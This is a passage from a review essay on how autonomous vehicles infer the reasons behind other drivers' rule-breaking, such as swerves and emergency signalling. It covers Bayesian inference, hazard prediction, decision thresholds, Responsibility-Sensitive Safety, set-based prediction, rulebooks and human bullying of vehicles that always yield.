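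Fisac and colleagues read a low β as a sign that the robot's model does not explain what the person is doing, whereas researchers had traditionally read it as a sign that the person was behaving irrationally. Their reading suits emergency improvisation much better, because a driver who swerves round a child is acting sensibly and looks irrational only to a car whose model of the road does not include the child.

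The robot estimates β from behaviour, again by Bayes' rule. Suppose that β is either 5 or 0.5, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1. The person has two possible actions and takes the one worse by one unit of Q. The probability of that choice is 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is about 0.0067 if β is 5 and 0.378 if β is 0.5. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.0060 and 0.0378. The probability that β is 0.5, given her choice, is therefore 0.0378/0.0438, or about 0.86.

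One surprising action thus cuts the robot's confidence in its model from 90% to 14%. Its forecasts also become less certain, and the probability it gives to the person taking the better action next time falls from 0.96 to 0.67. Confidence returns more slowly, since she would have to choose the better action four times in a row before the high value of β again became the more probable one. This slower recovery is useful because an agent that has just broken one expectation may well break another. In practice the robot considers about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

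To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They then replayed the recordings in a simulation where a small drone had to cross the same space. The drone either estimated β as it went or kept it fixed, at 0.05 (very low confidence) or 10 (very high confidence).

In the simplest setting, people walked straight to a destination that the drone knew, and all three versions did about equally well. In another, people had to walk round a coffee spill that was not on the drone's map. The version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the two fixed versions, which came closer to the walker. In the last setting, people walked to two known destinations and then to one that the drone did not know. The three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

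The coffee spill is a harmless version of the child in the road. The person deviates for a reason the robot never identifies, and the robot still stays out of her way. This evidence is only suggestive for cars, because the drone's planned speed was at most 0.25 m/s and the walks were recordings, so nobody could react to it. A slow drone can respond to a wider forecast by keeping its distance, but at a closing speed of 100 km/h, a forecast that allows the oncoming car to go almost anywhere may leave no free space, which is the main difficulty with worst-case prediction.

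A low β also does not show why a driver departed from the model. Confidence in the model of a driver who wants to stay in her lane falls whether she is asleep or avoiding a child. The estimate is therefore best used alongside the list of reasons, to check whether to trust that list.

### Goal recognition

A driverless car may need to know where the other driver is going more urgently than why she broke the rule. Goal recognition uses the same calculation, but with possible destinations instead of reasons. In the two-car example, the oncoming driver might be aiming for her own lane, the far verge or a gateway on the wrong side of the road.

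The method comes from cognitive science, where Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe presented goal inference as inverse planning in 2007. Fisac and colleagues extend it by estimating the goal and β together. They suggest estimating a driver's state in the same way, as "distracted", "cautious" or "aggressive".

Estimating them together matters because β determines how much the car can infer from a single movement. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be heading for her own lane or the verge, and she then turns her wheels towards her own lane. Suppose also that this action's Q is one unit higher than its alternative's if she wants her lane, and one unit lower if she wants the verge. With a β of 5, the probability that she wants her lane rises from 0.5 to 0.99. With a β of 0.5, it rises only to 0.62. If she is skidding, a car that assumes a high β will therefore settle on one explanation of her steering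 far too early.

Goal recognition can also work when an agent can't tell why another agent broke a rule. If an autonomous car can tell that a driver is returning to her lane, it does not matter much whether she left it to avoid a dog or because she was answering a text message. The reason does matter if she was avoiding something that is still on the road.

### Other drivers as sensors

If the oncoming driver has swerved to miss a child, the child is probably close to where she left her lane and may continue into the driverless car's path. The car can then treat her swerve as evidence about what is on the road, as well as about her. Several research groups have used other people's behaviour in this way to locate hazards that an automated vehicle cannot see.

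The phrase "people as sensors" comes from a 2017 paper of that name by Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues. Five people drove towards a crossing in a simulator, 1,440 times in all. In half the runs a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop, and sometimes stepped boldly into the road. The researchers grouped the drivers' speeds, accelerations and distances from the crossing into ten typical patterns, then calculated how often each pattern occurred when a given patch of road was occupied.

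With these frequencies, an automated car following in the next lane could use Bayes' rule to fill in the part of its map that the other car was hiding. The method's map error averaged 0.169, against 1.085 for a standard map that ignored the driver's behaviour. By the end of the runs the gap had narrowed, with errors of 0.289 for the method and 0.377 for the standard map.

The results on real video were more mixed. Afolabi and colleagues took short clips of street crossings and measured the probability the method assigned to the pedestrian's true position. Without information about the driver, this was 0.064. It rose to 0.257 when the driver had stopped and to 0.080 when she was slowing down, but fell to 0.002 when she was moving fast.

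This last figure should worry anyone who wants to use the method in emergencies. Every one of these cases involved a pedestrian, yet when a driver kept up her speed, the software almost ruled out the place where the pedestrian was. The researchers point out that fast-moving cars were under-represented in their data, and that steady speed reveals little about hidden obstacles without more context. But the problem goes beyond the data, because a distracted driver does not brake for a child. Her steady speed shows that the road is clear only if she is paying attention. A cautious system would raise its estimate of a hazard a good deal when a driver brakes, and lower it only slightly when she drives steadily.

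In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used the inference to plan the automated car's own driving. They again modelled the human driver as noisily rational, with the likelihood of an action falling exponentially as the action becomes worse for the driver. They simulated a single scene, in which a human-driven car blocks the automated car's view of a crossing.

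When the human driver slowed, Sun and colleagues' automated car quickly raised its estimate of the probability that somebody was crossing, and it prepared to stop before it could see the pedestrian. A more aggressive version that ignored the human driver braked hard on seeing the pedestrian but still failed to yield. When nobody was crossing and the human driver kept going, Sun and colleagues' car also kept its speed, while a conservative version slowed unnecessarily. The comparison shows how inferring the reason for the human driver's behaviour can help, but it covers only one scene and gives no success rates, so it cannot show how often the inference works.

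The same behaviour can be consistent with several different scenes that the observer cannot see. A driver moving at a steady speed may be on an empty road or in a stream of traffic. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, therefore trained a neural network to take one second of a driver's motion and produce several possible maps of the space in front of that driver, each with a probability. The system then combines the maps from all visible drivers, using a method that distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. In one scene from a real junction without traffic lights, four drivers had stopped for a car that the automated vehicle could not see, and the combined map correctly showed that something was there.

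Overall, the new system classified 72.2% of hidden map cells correctly, against 68.2% for an adapted version of Afolabi and colleagues' method. However, most hidden cells are empty, so this score mainly reflects how well each system recognises empty road. In occupied cells, the new system was right 66.0% of the time and the older method 83.4%. Itkina and colleagues explain that the older method tends to classify cells as occupied, and they show that their own maps capture the general layout better. The older method's bias may still be preferable for avoiding a collision with a hidden child.

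These studies dealt with ordinary responses such as braking, stopping and waiting, and none included a driver who broke a rule to avoid a hazard. A swerve across the centre line should be stronger evidence of a hazard than gentle braking, because few attentive drivers would do it without a reason, but some inattentive drivers do it too. An agent that infers a hidden child from the swerve can therefore be no more confident that the child is there than that the driver was avoiding something.

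### Forecasting a breach before it happens

All these methods start after somebody has done something unusual. A car would have more time to respond if it could predict the breach. Gressenbuch and Althoff tried this in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), using temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times.

A rule in this form gives both a verdict of "kept" or "broken" and a number, called the robustness degree, for how far a vehicle is from breaking the rule. If the limit is 100 km/h, a car at 90 has a margin of 10 and a car at 110 has a margin of −10. For rules with several conditions, the researchers first put speeds, distances and angles on a common scale. The overall margin is then the smallest of the individual margins if the conditions are joined by "and", or the largest if they are joined by "or". A shrinking margin may show that a breach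 is coming.

Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks on such margins, along with the vehicles' positions and speeds, using recordings from six sections of German motorway. The networks had to use 1.6 seconds of driving to predict breaches of three rules over the next 4 seconds. They predicted speeding well over the whole period, since speeding drivers tend to keep speeding. They predicted tailgating well at first, but less well further ahead.

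Breaking the third rule, which forbids unnecessary hard braking, is the closest to emergency improvisation. The networks did much worse on this rule and could not recognise breaches more than about 2 seconds ahead. Unnecessary braking occurred in only 0.02% of the recorded time steps, compared with 36.65% for speeding, so the networks had few examples to learn from. The researchers also point out that such braking by definition has no apparent reason.

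But their formula treats hard braking as unnecessary unless the driver is too close to the vehicle ahead or that vehicle is braking hard itself. A driver who brakes hard for a deer or a fallen ladder therefore counts as breaking the rule. Some of the rule-breaking in the recordings may have been reasonable, and no network could have predicted it from vehicle movements alone.

At this stage the rarity of emergencies causes trouble, because the system has to pick out a few breaches from a great deal of ordinary driving. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of unnecessary braking and raise a false alarm in 1% of other time steps. If such braking occurs in 0.02% of steps, fewer than one alarm in 50 is correct. A car that braked at every alarm would itself be a hazard, much like Autoware when it stopped at a green light. A car can still use a weak forecast to prepare, for example by leaving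 a slightly larger gap.

Logic can also help after the breach by checking whether the other driver had an excuse. Manas and colleagues describe a system that attaches exceptions to each rule. For instance, a driver must not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. The system is mainly meant to record whether an automated vehicle's own breaches were justified, but a car could apply the same test to others. If its cameras show a stalled van in the oncoming lane, the crossing is easy to explain. The test works only for excuses that somebody has written down and that the car can see, so it would miss a child hidden from the car's view.

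### Language and vision-language models

Most of the systems described so far date from 2017 to 2021. Their designers had to specify the possible reasons, goals or rules in advance, or train a network for one kind of scene. Newer systems use vision-language models, which take in images, produce text and contain general knowledge about why drivers do odd things.

The closest of these to the two-car problem comes from *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which collects 523 driving scenes in which something visible, such as another vehicle's unexpected braking, hints at a hazard that is still hidden. In the median scene, the hazard becomes visible 1.63 seconds after the hint, and the collision or near-collision comes about 2.9 seconds after it, which is almost exactly the time available in the two-car example.

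The researchers trained seven models to describe the scene, identify the unusual cue, infer the hidden hazard, suggest a response and give a short driving command, in that order. Each model received five images from the two seconds before the moment of judgement, none of which showed the hazard. In one motorway scene, the brake lights of a car ahead came on. Before training, one model identified nothing unusual and recommended keeping the same speed. After training, it inferred a hidden obstacle and recommended slowing down.

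Training improved the recommended actions much more than the explanations. For the largest tested version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, the score for the action rose from 0.595 to 0.807 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for identifying the hazard rose only from 0.359 to 0.389, which is well within the margin of error on a test set of roughly 80 scenes. The score for avoiding unsupported claims about risks rose from 0.043 to 0.261, so even the trained model often described dangers that the evidence didn't support. Another language model assigned the scores, guided by experts' notes on each scene.

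One especially relevant category contains scenes where another road user is about to change movement suddenly. The trained model scored 0.037 there for avoiding unsupported claims, even though the figure includes scenes from its training data. Liu, Yan and colleagues inspected poor answers across the whole collection and found that about four in five mixed up which vehicle was where or what it was doing. In the two-car example, that kind of mistake could produce an explanation that places the child in the wrong lane.

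Encouragingly, a model can recommend a good action without being able to explain why it is needed. "Slow down and keep to the lane" is a good response to many different hazards, so the model does not need to know which one is present. But this also means that a good driving record would not show that the model understands other drivers. A lack of understanding would show up in scenes where the right action depends on why another driver has broken a rule.

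A related system, *VLM-VPI* (2026), uses two models. One describes the image from the front camera. The other reads this description and movement data to infer what a pedestrian intends to do, guided by a few worked examples from real encounters in which the pedestrian's true intention is known. Keeping measured speeds and positions separate from the image description seems sensible, because the models in the other study often confused them. A wrong description would still mislead the second model, though.

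Language models partly solve the problem that the older methods' list of reasons may omit the true one. They can suggest a burst tyre or a loose dog even if no developer thought of either. But they also often suggest false explanations, such as a dog that isn't there, so it makes sense to add their suggestions to the list and then test each against the other car's measured movements.

### Whether there is time

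In the two-car example, the driverless car has about 1.6 seconds to begin braking. Once the likelihoods are available, the Bayesian calculation takes a negligible part of that time. Even Itkina and colleagues' system, which needs much more computation, updates its map 56 times a second.

Collecting the evidence takes longer. The systems described above use between half a second and two seconds of observed movement, but much of that movement can come from before the crossing. If the driverless car has been tracking the oncoming car, it already has data showing whether she was wandering in her lane for the past few seconds or driving steadily until she suddenly braked. But it still has to observe her behaviour after the crossing, which is the best guide to where she will go next.

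Vision-language models are much slower. Liu, Yan and colleagues timed two on data-centre hardware, and the smaller took 1.49 seconds to produce a full answer while the larger took 2.35. The smaller model would finish barely in time for the car to brake, and the larger one too late. Leaving out the explanation saves little time, since the models still took 1.15 and 2.02 seconds to give a driving command alone. Faster hardware will shorten these times, but for now a car cannot wait for such an answer before it reacts.

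It can use the models earlier instead. *Vision and Language* (2026), which tests three ways of using such models in driving, concludes that they are most useful for expressing risk, intent and limits on behaviour, and less useful for generating the vehicle's exact path. A model could continuously assess the road, noting the school, the parked vans and the slow lorry in the oncoming lane. That assessment would set the priors, and a fast calculation would combine them with the movements of any car that crossed the line. This approach is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on a car coming the wrong way.

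An agent also has to decide whether the inference is worth making. Gurney (2026) argues in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers study how a machine should reason about other minds and neglect when it should. In Gurney's model, such reasoning is useful only if the agents have different information, and its value also depends on the complexity of the situation and the agent's capability. The agent can also reject its own conclusion if it seems implausible in context. Gurney has not yet tested the model, even in simulation.

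The two-car example meets the condition about information, because the oncoming driver may have seen a child that the driverless car has not. But in the first half-second, knowing whether she is dodging a child or asleep would change little, since the car has good reason to brake in either case. Knowing becomes more useful a moment later, when the car has to decide whether to move aside and which way. By then it has also seen whether she has started to steer back.

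The car has much longer to collect evidence in the case of the father driving his daughter to hospital. Each further cue that fits an emergency better than impatience raises the odds of an emergency, provided the software doesn't count 30 seconds of flashing lights as 30 separate pieces of evidence.

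## Choosing between making way and holding to the rules

After half a minute of the father's horn and hazard lights, a driverless car ahead of him might estimate a 30% chance of a real emergency. That may well be enough to justify pulling over. Pulling over for an impatient driver wastes a few seconds, while delaying an injured child could do lasting harm, so a car should sometimes make way even when an emergency is unlikely.

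### A threshold for making way

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. If it is real, making way gains B compared with holding to the rules. If it is not, making way costs C. The expected gain from making way is

p × B − (1 − p) × C,

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

B is also the harm done by a missed accommodation, and C is the harm done by a false one. If B is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the developer does not have to choose a unit.

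Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* *The threshold model revisited* bases it on four utilities, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who is or is not ill. B is how much treatment benefits a sick patient, and C is how much it harms a healthy one.

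Suppose that 5% of the drivers who come up fast behind a driverless car have a real emergency. That is below the 9% threshold, so the car should carry on as normal. If a driver then sounds her horn and switches on her hazard lights, and this is 20 times as likely in a real emergency as otherwise, the odds of an emergency rise from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51%, which is far above the threshold. Even a cue about twice as likely in a real emergency would have been enough to raise the probability above 9%.

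The answer changes if making way is dangerous. If the driverless car has to mount a pavement with people on it, C might be as large as B. The threshold is then 0.5, so a probability of 0.51 barely justifies the manoeuvre. The threshold also rises if making way may not help. If the father has only an even chance of getting past afterwards because the road ahead is full, B falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises to 0.17.

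Whoever chooses these values must judge how to weigh one person's emergency against other people's time and safety. Reed and colleagues want legislators to approve this kind of judgement. But the estimates can be rough. With a probability of 0.51, the car should make way whether B is twice C or a hundred times C.

### Braking before knowing why

The threshold formula compares two actions in two situations. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* presents it as a simple case of a more general method, which is to weight each action's loss in each situation by the probability of that situation and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The two-car example needs the general method because the driverless car has more than two options. The collision risks below are illustrative.

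| Response | Risk if she is avoiding a hazard | Risk if she is inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Brake and move towards own edge | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Swerve into the opposite lane | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Braking and moving towards the edge gives the other driver more time and room, whether she stays where she is or returns to her lane. Swerving left works fairly well if she stays, but badly if she returns.

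Holding course is worse than braking in both columns, so the car can rule it out without estimating how likely each explanation is. If q is the probability of inattention and hazard avoidance is the only alternative, the risk is 0.03 + 0.17q for braking and 0.6 − 0.45q for swerving. The two are equal when q is 0.57/0.62, so swerving is less risky only if inattention is more than about 92% likely.

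In the earlier Bayesian example, there was a 92% probability that the driver of a car drifting across at a shallow angle without braking was inattentive. If the remaining 8% of drivers all mean to return to their own lane, both responses carry a risk of about 0.19.

But the table counts all collisions equally, although some are worse than others. If the driverless car has stopped and the other car is still doing 50 km/h, they meet at half the original closing speed and the crash releases a quarter of the energy. If collisions after braking are on average less than three-quarters as harmful as collisions after swerving, braking is better even when the other driver is certainly asleep.

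A car that knew her motive for certain would brake if she were avoiding a hazard and swerve if she were inattentive. The table also shows that this would lower the risk by at most about 5 percentage points compared with the best choice made without knowing. Waiting half a second to find out would use up 14 of the 80 metres.

Driving manuals reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Manitoba Public Insurance's *If a vehicle suddenly approaches from the opposite direction in your lane* tells drivers to brake hard, move onto the right-hand shoulder and sound the horn, since the other driver may realise what is happening and steer back. It also tells them never to swerve left and, if they have to hit something, to hit a bush or snowbank. New York's manual, quoted in Automotive Fleet, warns that a driver who swerves left may meet the other car as it returns to its own lane.

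So the car can choose its first response while knowing very little about the other driver's intent. Intent matters when the best response to one motive is a bad response to another and no other response is acceptable for both. For example, a driver who has given up on returning to her lane may be heading for the verge on the driverless car's side. Moving to that edge would block her escape, so braking in a straight line would be better. But hard braking can be dangerous when a lorry is close behind, and a narrow bridge may have no edge to move to.

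Intent also matters if the car is going to do anything risky, disruptive or actively helpful. Stopping across the lane to shield a child makes sense only if there probably is a child.

### Two sensible swerves

In the table, the other driver's behaviour is fixed, but an alert driver is also trying to predict what the driverless car will do. Suppose she can return to her lane or stay out, and the driverless car can keep right or swerve left.

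| | Driverless car keeps right | Driverless car swerves left |
|---|---|---|
| She returns to her lane | They pass | They collide |
| She stays out | They collide | They pass |

If a human driver and a driverless car each react to where the other is now, the driver sees a car in the lane she has entered and steers back, while the driverless car detects her in its lane and steers left. Each swerve is sensible given the other's current position, but together they cause a head-on crash. Something similar happened at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended.

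Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does well only if the two choices fit together. If she returns with probability r, the driverless car will crash with probability 1 − r if it keeps right and r if it swerves, so keeping right is better when r is above one half. She faces the same calculation about the car. If neither can predict the other and both choose at random, they crash half the time.

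A known habit removes much of this uncertainty. If driverless cars always keep right, and 95% of the alert drivers who cross the line expect this and return, 5% of such encounters end in a crash. If a car instead predicts which way each driver will go and moves the other way, and its predictions are right 90% of the time, 10% of encounters end in a crash. To be worth having, such a car would have to predict drivers more reliably than they follow the convention. It might also make drivers less predictable, since each would have to guess what the car will infer about her.

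This is a good argument for predictability, but it applies only to drivers who act on what they expect others to do. A sleeping driver expects nothing of the driverless car. Keeping right and braking is still a reasonable response to her because it gives her more room and softens any impact, which makes it a better convention than keeping right alone.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Several methods protect a driverless car against other people's violations, whatever the reason for them. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas. Its aim is a car that never causes a collision and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The car may still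 be in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

RSS defines a safe distance along the road and another across it. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only when both distances are too short. For two cars approaching each other, the safe distance along the road is the distance they would need if both accelerated during their response times and then braked to a stop:

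d = (v₁ + v₁′)/2 × ρ₁ + v₁′²/(2b₁) + (v₂ + v₂′)/2 × ρ₂ + v₂′²/(2b₂).

Here v is a car's speed, ρ its response time and b its braking rate. The speed at the end of the response time is v′ = v + ρa, where a is the assumed acceleration. Car 1 is in its proper lane, so RSS lets it brake more gently than car 2.

The original formula has a single response time, but Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an RSS software library, suggests 1 second for the automated car and 2 seconds for everyone else. It also suggests an acceleration of 3.5 m/s² for both cars, and braking of 3 m/s² for the automated car and 4 m/s² for the oncoming one. With these values, at 50 km/h, the automated car covers 15.6 m while responding and 50.4 m while braking, and the oncoming car covers 34.8 m and 54.5 m. The safe distance is the sum of these, about 155 m. If both cars responded within 1 second,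 it would be about 119 m.

In the two-car example, the cars are only 80 m apart, but they were not in danger while each kept to its lane because the sideways distance between them was safe. The danger begins as the human driver crosses into the other lane. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the basic duty under RSS concerns sideways movement. She must stop moving sideways towards the driverless car, and it must not move sideways towards her. If she had already been in the wrong lane when the gap shrank to 155 m, both cars would have had to brake.

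A further rule covers a driver who ignores her duty. If the driverless car can avoid the collision without causing another, it must. The car assumes that she will keep her current acceleration and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids her and ends the danger. The manoeuvre must respect the car's basic duties, which effectively excludes swerving left towards her once the response time is over. Intel's suggested limit on sideways acceleration, 0.2 m/s², allows the car to shift only 0.84 m to the right in 2.9 seconds, so it must avoid her mainly by braking.

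But the extra duty applies only if some permitted manoeuvre avoids the collision altogether. If she stays in the driverless car's lane at 50 km/h, braking only delays the impact, and 0.84 m is unlikely to be enough to get out of her way. On a literal reading, RSS then does not require the driverless car to brake at all. UN Regulation No. 157 is better because it requires an automated system to reduce the danger even when it cannot prevent the crash. A developer could easily add the same requirement to RSS.

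The mathematical case for RSS is strong when its assumptions hold. Two cars can collide only after a dangerous situation has begun, and if both respond properly from that moment, they avoid the collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for movement along the road with a computer-checked proof. But a driver who swerves across the line breaks the assumption behind the proof, whatever her reason. Under RSS, she is also responsible even if she was avoiding a child, which is harsher than the sudden emergency doctrine. This affects who is blamed afterwards, but not what the driverless car should do.

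Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain that if the car allowed for unlimited braking by the car in front, it would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, which would make normal traffic impossible. They think regulators should set the limits, but this is hard to do. Intel's documentation, for example, gives 8 m/s² as a rule of thumb for maximum braking but notes that modern cars can reach 12 m/s².

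### Set-based prediction

RSS checks distances between pairs of cars. Set-based prediction instead calculates every place another road user could reach within the next few seconds, and the driverless car must choose a path that avoids all of them. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) keep these areas manageable by assuming, as a default, that other motor vehicles do not accelerate or brake at more than 8 m/s², exceed the speed limit by more than 20%, or enter a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

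When a road user breaks one of these limits, the software loosens or drops it. If a car is travelling at 1.4 times the speed limit, the software raises the car's assumed maximum speed to 1.5 times the limit. If a car is on the wrong side of the road, the software stops assuming that it will keep to lanes in its own direction. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT*, which describes the prediction tool, the software makes these changes separately for each road user as soon as it detects a violation. The predicted area then grows, leaving the driverless car less space. The model by Schumann and colleagues relaxes its assumption about norms in much the same way.

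In the two-car example, the area grows very fast. If the oncoming car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, then after one second it could be up to 4 m from where it would have been at constant speed and direction, and after two seconds up to 16 m. That covers both lanes and the verges, so no path past the car is guaranteed to be clear.

If the driverless car brakes immediately, it will at least stop before the other car can reach it, even if that car accelerates at the maximum rate. This meets a standard called passive safety, which requires an automated vehicle to be at rest when any collision occurs. The guarantee is modest, because the passengers may still be hurt.

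Koschi and Althoff tested the prediction software in a BMW on four drives between Munich and a nearby town in March 2019. They planned the car's paths afterwards because they lacked official approval to let the system drive. In a few situations, the planner could not find a new safe path. In one of these, the software lacked data on who had right of way, so it included the possibility that an oncoming vehicle would cross the BMW's lane. A car that always planned for that possibility would often be unable to find a safe path.

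The assumption that others stay on permitted parts of the road failed for 2.27% of the 90,779 motor vehicles detected and 31.07% of the 4,770 cyclists. Most violations of this and the other assumptions came from measurement errors or incomplete maps, so the driverless car dropping an assumption about a road user is poor evidence of an emergency. Poor evidence is enough here, because the only immediate effect is that the car becomes more cautious around that road user.

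Developers can shrink the predicted areas by using each vehicle's recent behaviour, but this weakens the protection against sudden swerves. In a simulation in *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025), 89.13% of 1,500 predicted areas were correct, with the rate falling from 100% for the next time step to 76.67% for the tenth. Most errors came when the other vehicle changed manoeuvre, as an improvising driver does. The software corrects itself at the next update, but with 2.9 seconds available, a late correction may not help.

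*SanDRA* (2025) uses the same technique, set-based prediction, to check driving decisions made by a language model. Its guarantee covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules, so the check has to stop assuming that a driver who breaks those rules will follow them.

### Which violations to plan for

For both methods, somebody must decide what other road users might plausibly do. In April 2022, IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard on this question. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The standard lists common driving situations and the limits that a developer must assume in each. For a vehicle following another, for example, the developer must assume a maximum rate at which the one in front could brake.

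The overview gives these limits as symbols, without numerical values. IEEE's working group says a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose the values and update the assumptions as a situation develops. The group also says the standard does not guarantee a system's overall safety or cover errors in sensing and prediction.

IEEE 2846 accounts for some violations, such as another vehicle driving through a junction against a signal. But its scenario for oncoming traffic covers encounters such as legal overtaking, in which the vehicles can avoid a head-on collision without an emergency manoeuvre, so the two-car example falls outside it.

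But drivers who cross the centre line are foreseeable by IEEE's own definition, as Riexinger's crash records confirm. A developer could not reasonably assume that it never happens, but if she assumed that every oncoming car may cross at any moment, the driverless car could hardly use a two-lane road. A workable compromise is to expect oncoming cars to stay in their lanes until one starts to drift, and to watch closely for the drift.

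### Ranking the rules

A driverless car may also have to break one of its own rules in response, and the rulebooks that Manas and colleagues survey determine in advance which one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks that rule. A speeding rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. If the rules form a single ranking, the car compares two outcomes by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ.

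A car that cannot stop before an obstacle will therefore cross a double line to avoid it. In a harder example, crossing would lead to a crash with an oncoming vehicle. Here Censi and colleagues use two collision rules, and give avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They say this fully captures the idea behind RSS.

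In the two-car example, the driverless car can choose sensibly by following this rulebook, without any theory of mind. The top rule excludes swerving left because that could cause a collision for which the car is to blame. If the edge is clear, holding course and braking rank equally under that rule, and braking does better under the next one.

However, ranking fault above harm can give bad results. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that moving right would clip an unseen cyclist. If the developer ranks risks as strictly as outcomes, the driverless car will not move right, even if staying put greatly increases the chance of a head-on crash that would be the other driver's fault. The developer can avoid this by giving the two collision rules equal rank in the rulebook and combining them in a weighted sum. The car can then take a tiny risk of a collision that would be its own fault to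 avoid a large risk of one that would not.

Some rules also have to be flexible because another driver can make them impossible to keep. After an illegal cut-in, the car behind no longer has a safe following distance. A planner that treated this distance as an absolute requirement might find no acceptable path. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) therefore heavily penalises breaking the rule instead of forbidding it, so that the planner can still choose the best path.

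### Exploiting a machine that yields

If a driverless car reliably protects itself and others, people can learn to take advantage of it. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Adam Millard-Ball's analysis of crossing the street as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want the other to yield, but the result is terrible if neither does. Pedestrians often wait because a driver might be distracted or unwilling to stop. They have less reason to wait for a driverless car, which is never distracted and whose developer has almost certainly programmed it not to hit people.

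The threshold formula shows why a small change in reliability could matter so much. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian time worth 1 unit, and being hit would be a loss of 10,000 units. She gains on average by stepping out if the probability that the car stops is above 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. She should therefore wait if human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times, but can step out whenever she likes if driverless cars fail only once in 100,000 times.

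Millard-Ball outlines three possible results. Pedestrians may take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the outskirts. Governments may respond with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for collisions. Or people may keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still win a game of chicken. None of these results involves an emergency, but a driver who wants to get round a parked van before an oncoming driverless car arrives could reason as the pedestrians do.

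In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would barge through when a driverless car had right of way, and whether the car could discourage them. Participants played 20 rounds of an online game in which they and a simulated driverless car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started nearer had right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, less 1 cent for every two seconds they took, so they had a reason to barge through.

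In the control group, the driverless car always backed off to avoid a collision. In the other group it also backed off, but it sounded its horn and punished the player in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking the way for 18 seconds before crossing.

The researchers calculated this response as a "Stackelberg punishment". A Stackelberg player commits to a strategy first, expecting the other player to choose the best response to it. The punishing car chooses the strategy that earns it the most while limiting the other player's earnings, here to 2 cents. Without the limit, its best strategy would have been to take the bridge first every time. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely.

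About 15% of the players in each group never bullied the car. All 16 control players who bullied it once did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced punishment, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). In the control group, 32% described their driving as fair, compared with 73% of the punished group. Cooper and colleagues did not test punishment without the horn, so the horn may have contributed to the result, though players' comments suggest that the delay mattered more.

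The experiment is good evidence that some people will exploit a machine that always yields, at least when they earn money for it and nobody can get hurt. It is weaker evidence for having cars punish drivers on real roads, where a driver may never meet the same car again and an 18-second blockade would also hold up everyone behind her. None of the players had an emergency, either. If a father forced his way across the bridge to reach a hospital, his behaviour would look the same as a bully's, so the car would block him on his way home.

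### Making bluffing unprofitable

The punishing car is at least right to yield first and impose the penalty later, because a driver with a real emergency gets through when it matters. If the police, rather than the car, impose the penalty, she can also explain herself. Spain's Article 70 and the American rules for pilots already allow for such explanations. The next section describes experiments with sanctions in simulated societies of software agents.

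A penalty can deter bluffing even if the police check only a few cases. If a bluffing driver saves time worth €2 and the police investigate one case in 100, a fine of more than €200 means that bluffing loses money on average. The driverless car's cameras can record the manoeuvre and the other car's number plate, and a hospital admission can confirm the father's account. But investigators will sometimes make mistakes, and a driver who swerved round a dog may be unable to prove the dog existed. The penalty should therefore be low enough, and the standard of proof high enough, that drivers do not hesitate in a real emergency.

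Checking before making way is useful when there is time. The driverless car behind or ahead of the father can check whether he keeps signalling, and whether he slows down at junctions as Article 70 requires. Bluffers can imitate these signs, but many would have to do so before the signs became worthless. Suppose that, of 1,000 drivers who come up fast behind driverless cars, 50 have an emergency and 40 of those use horn and hazard lights, as do 38 of the other 950. The probability that a driver using these signals has an emergency is then 0.51, as before. With a threshold of 1/11, making way remains worthwhile until about 400 of the 950 are bluffing, roughly ten times as many.

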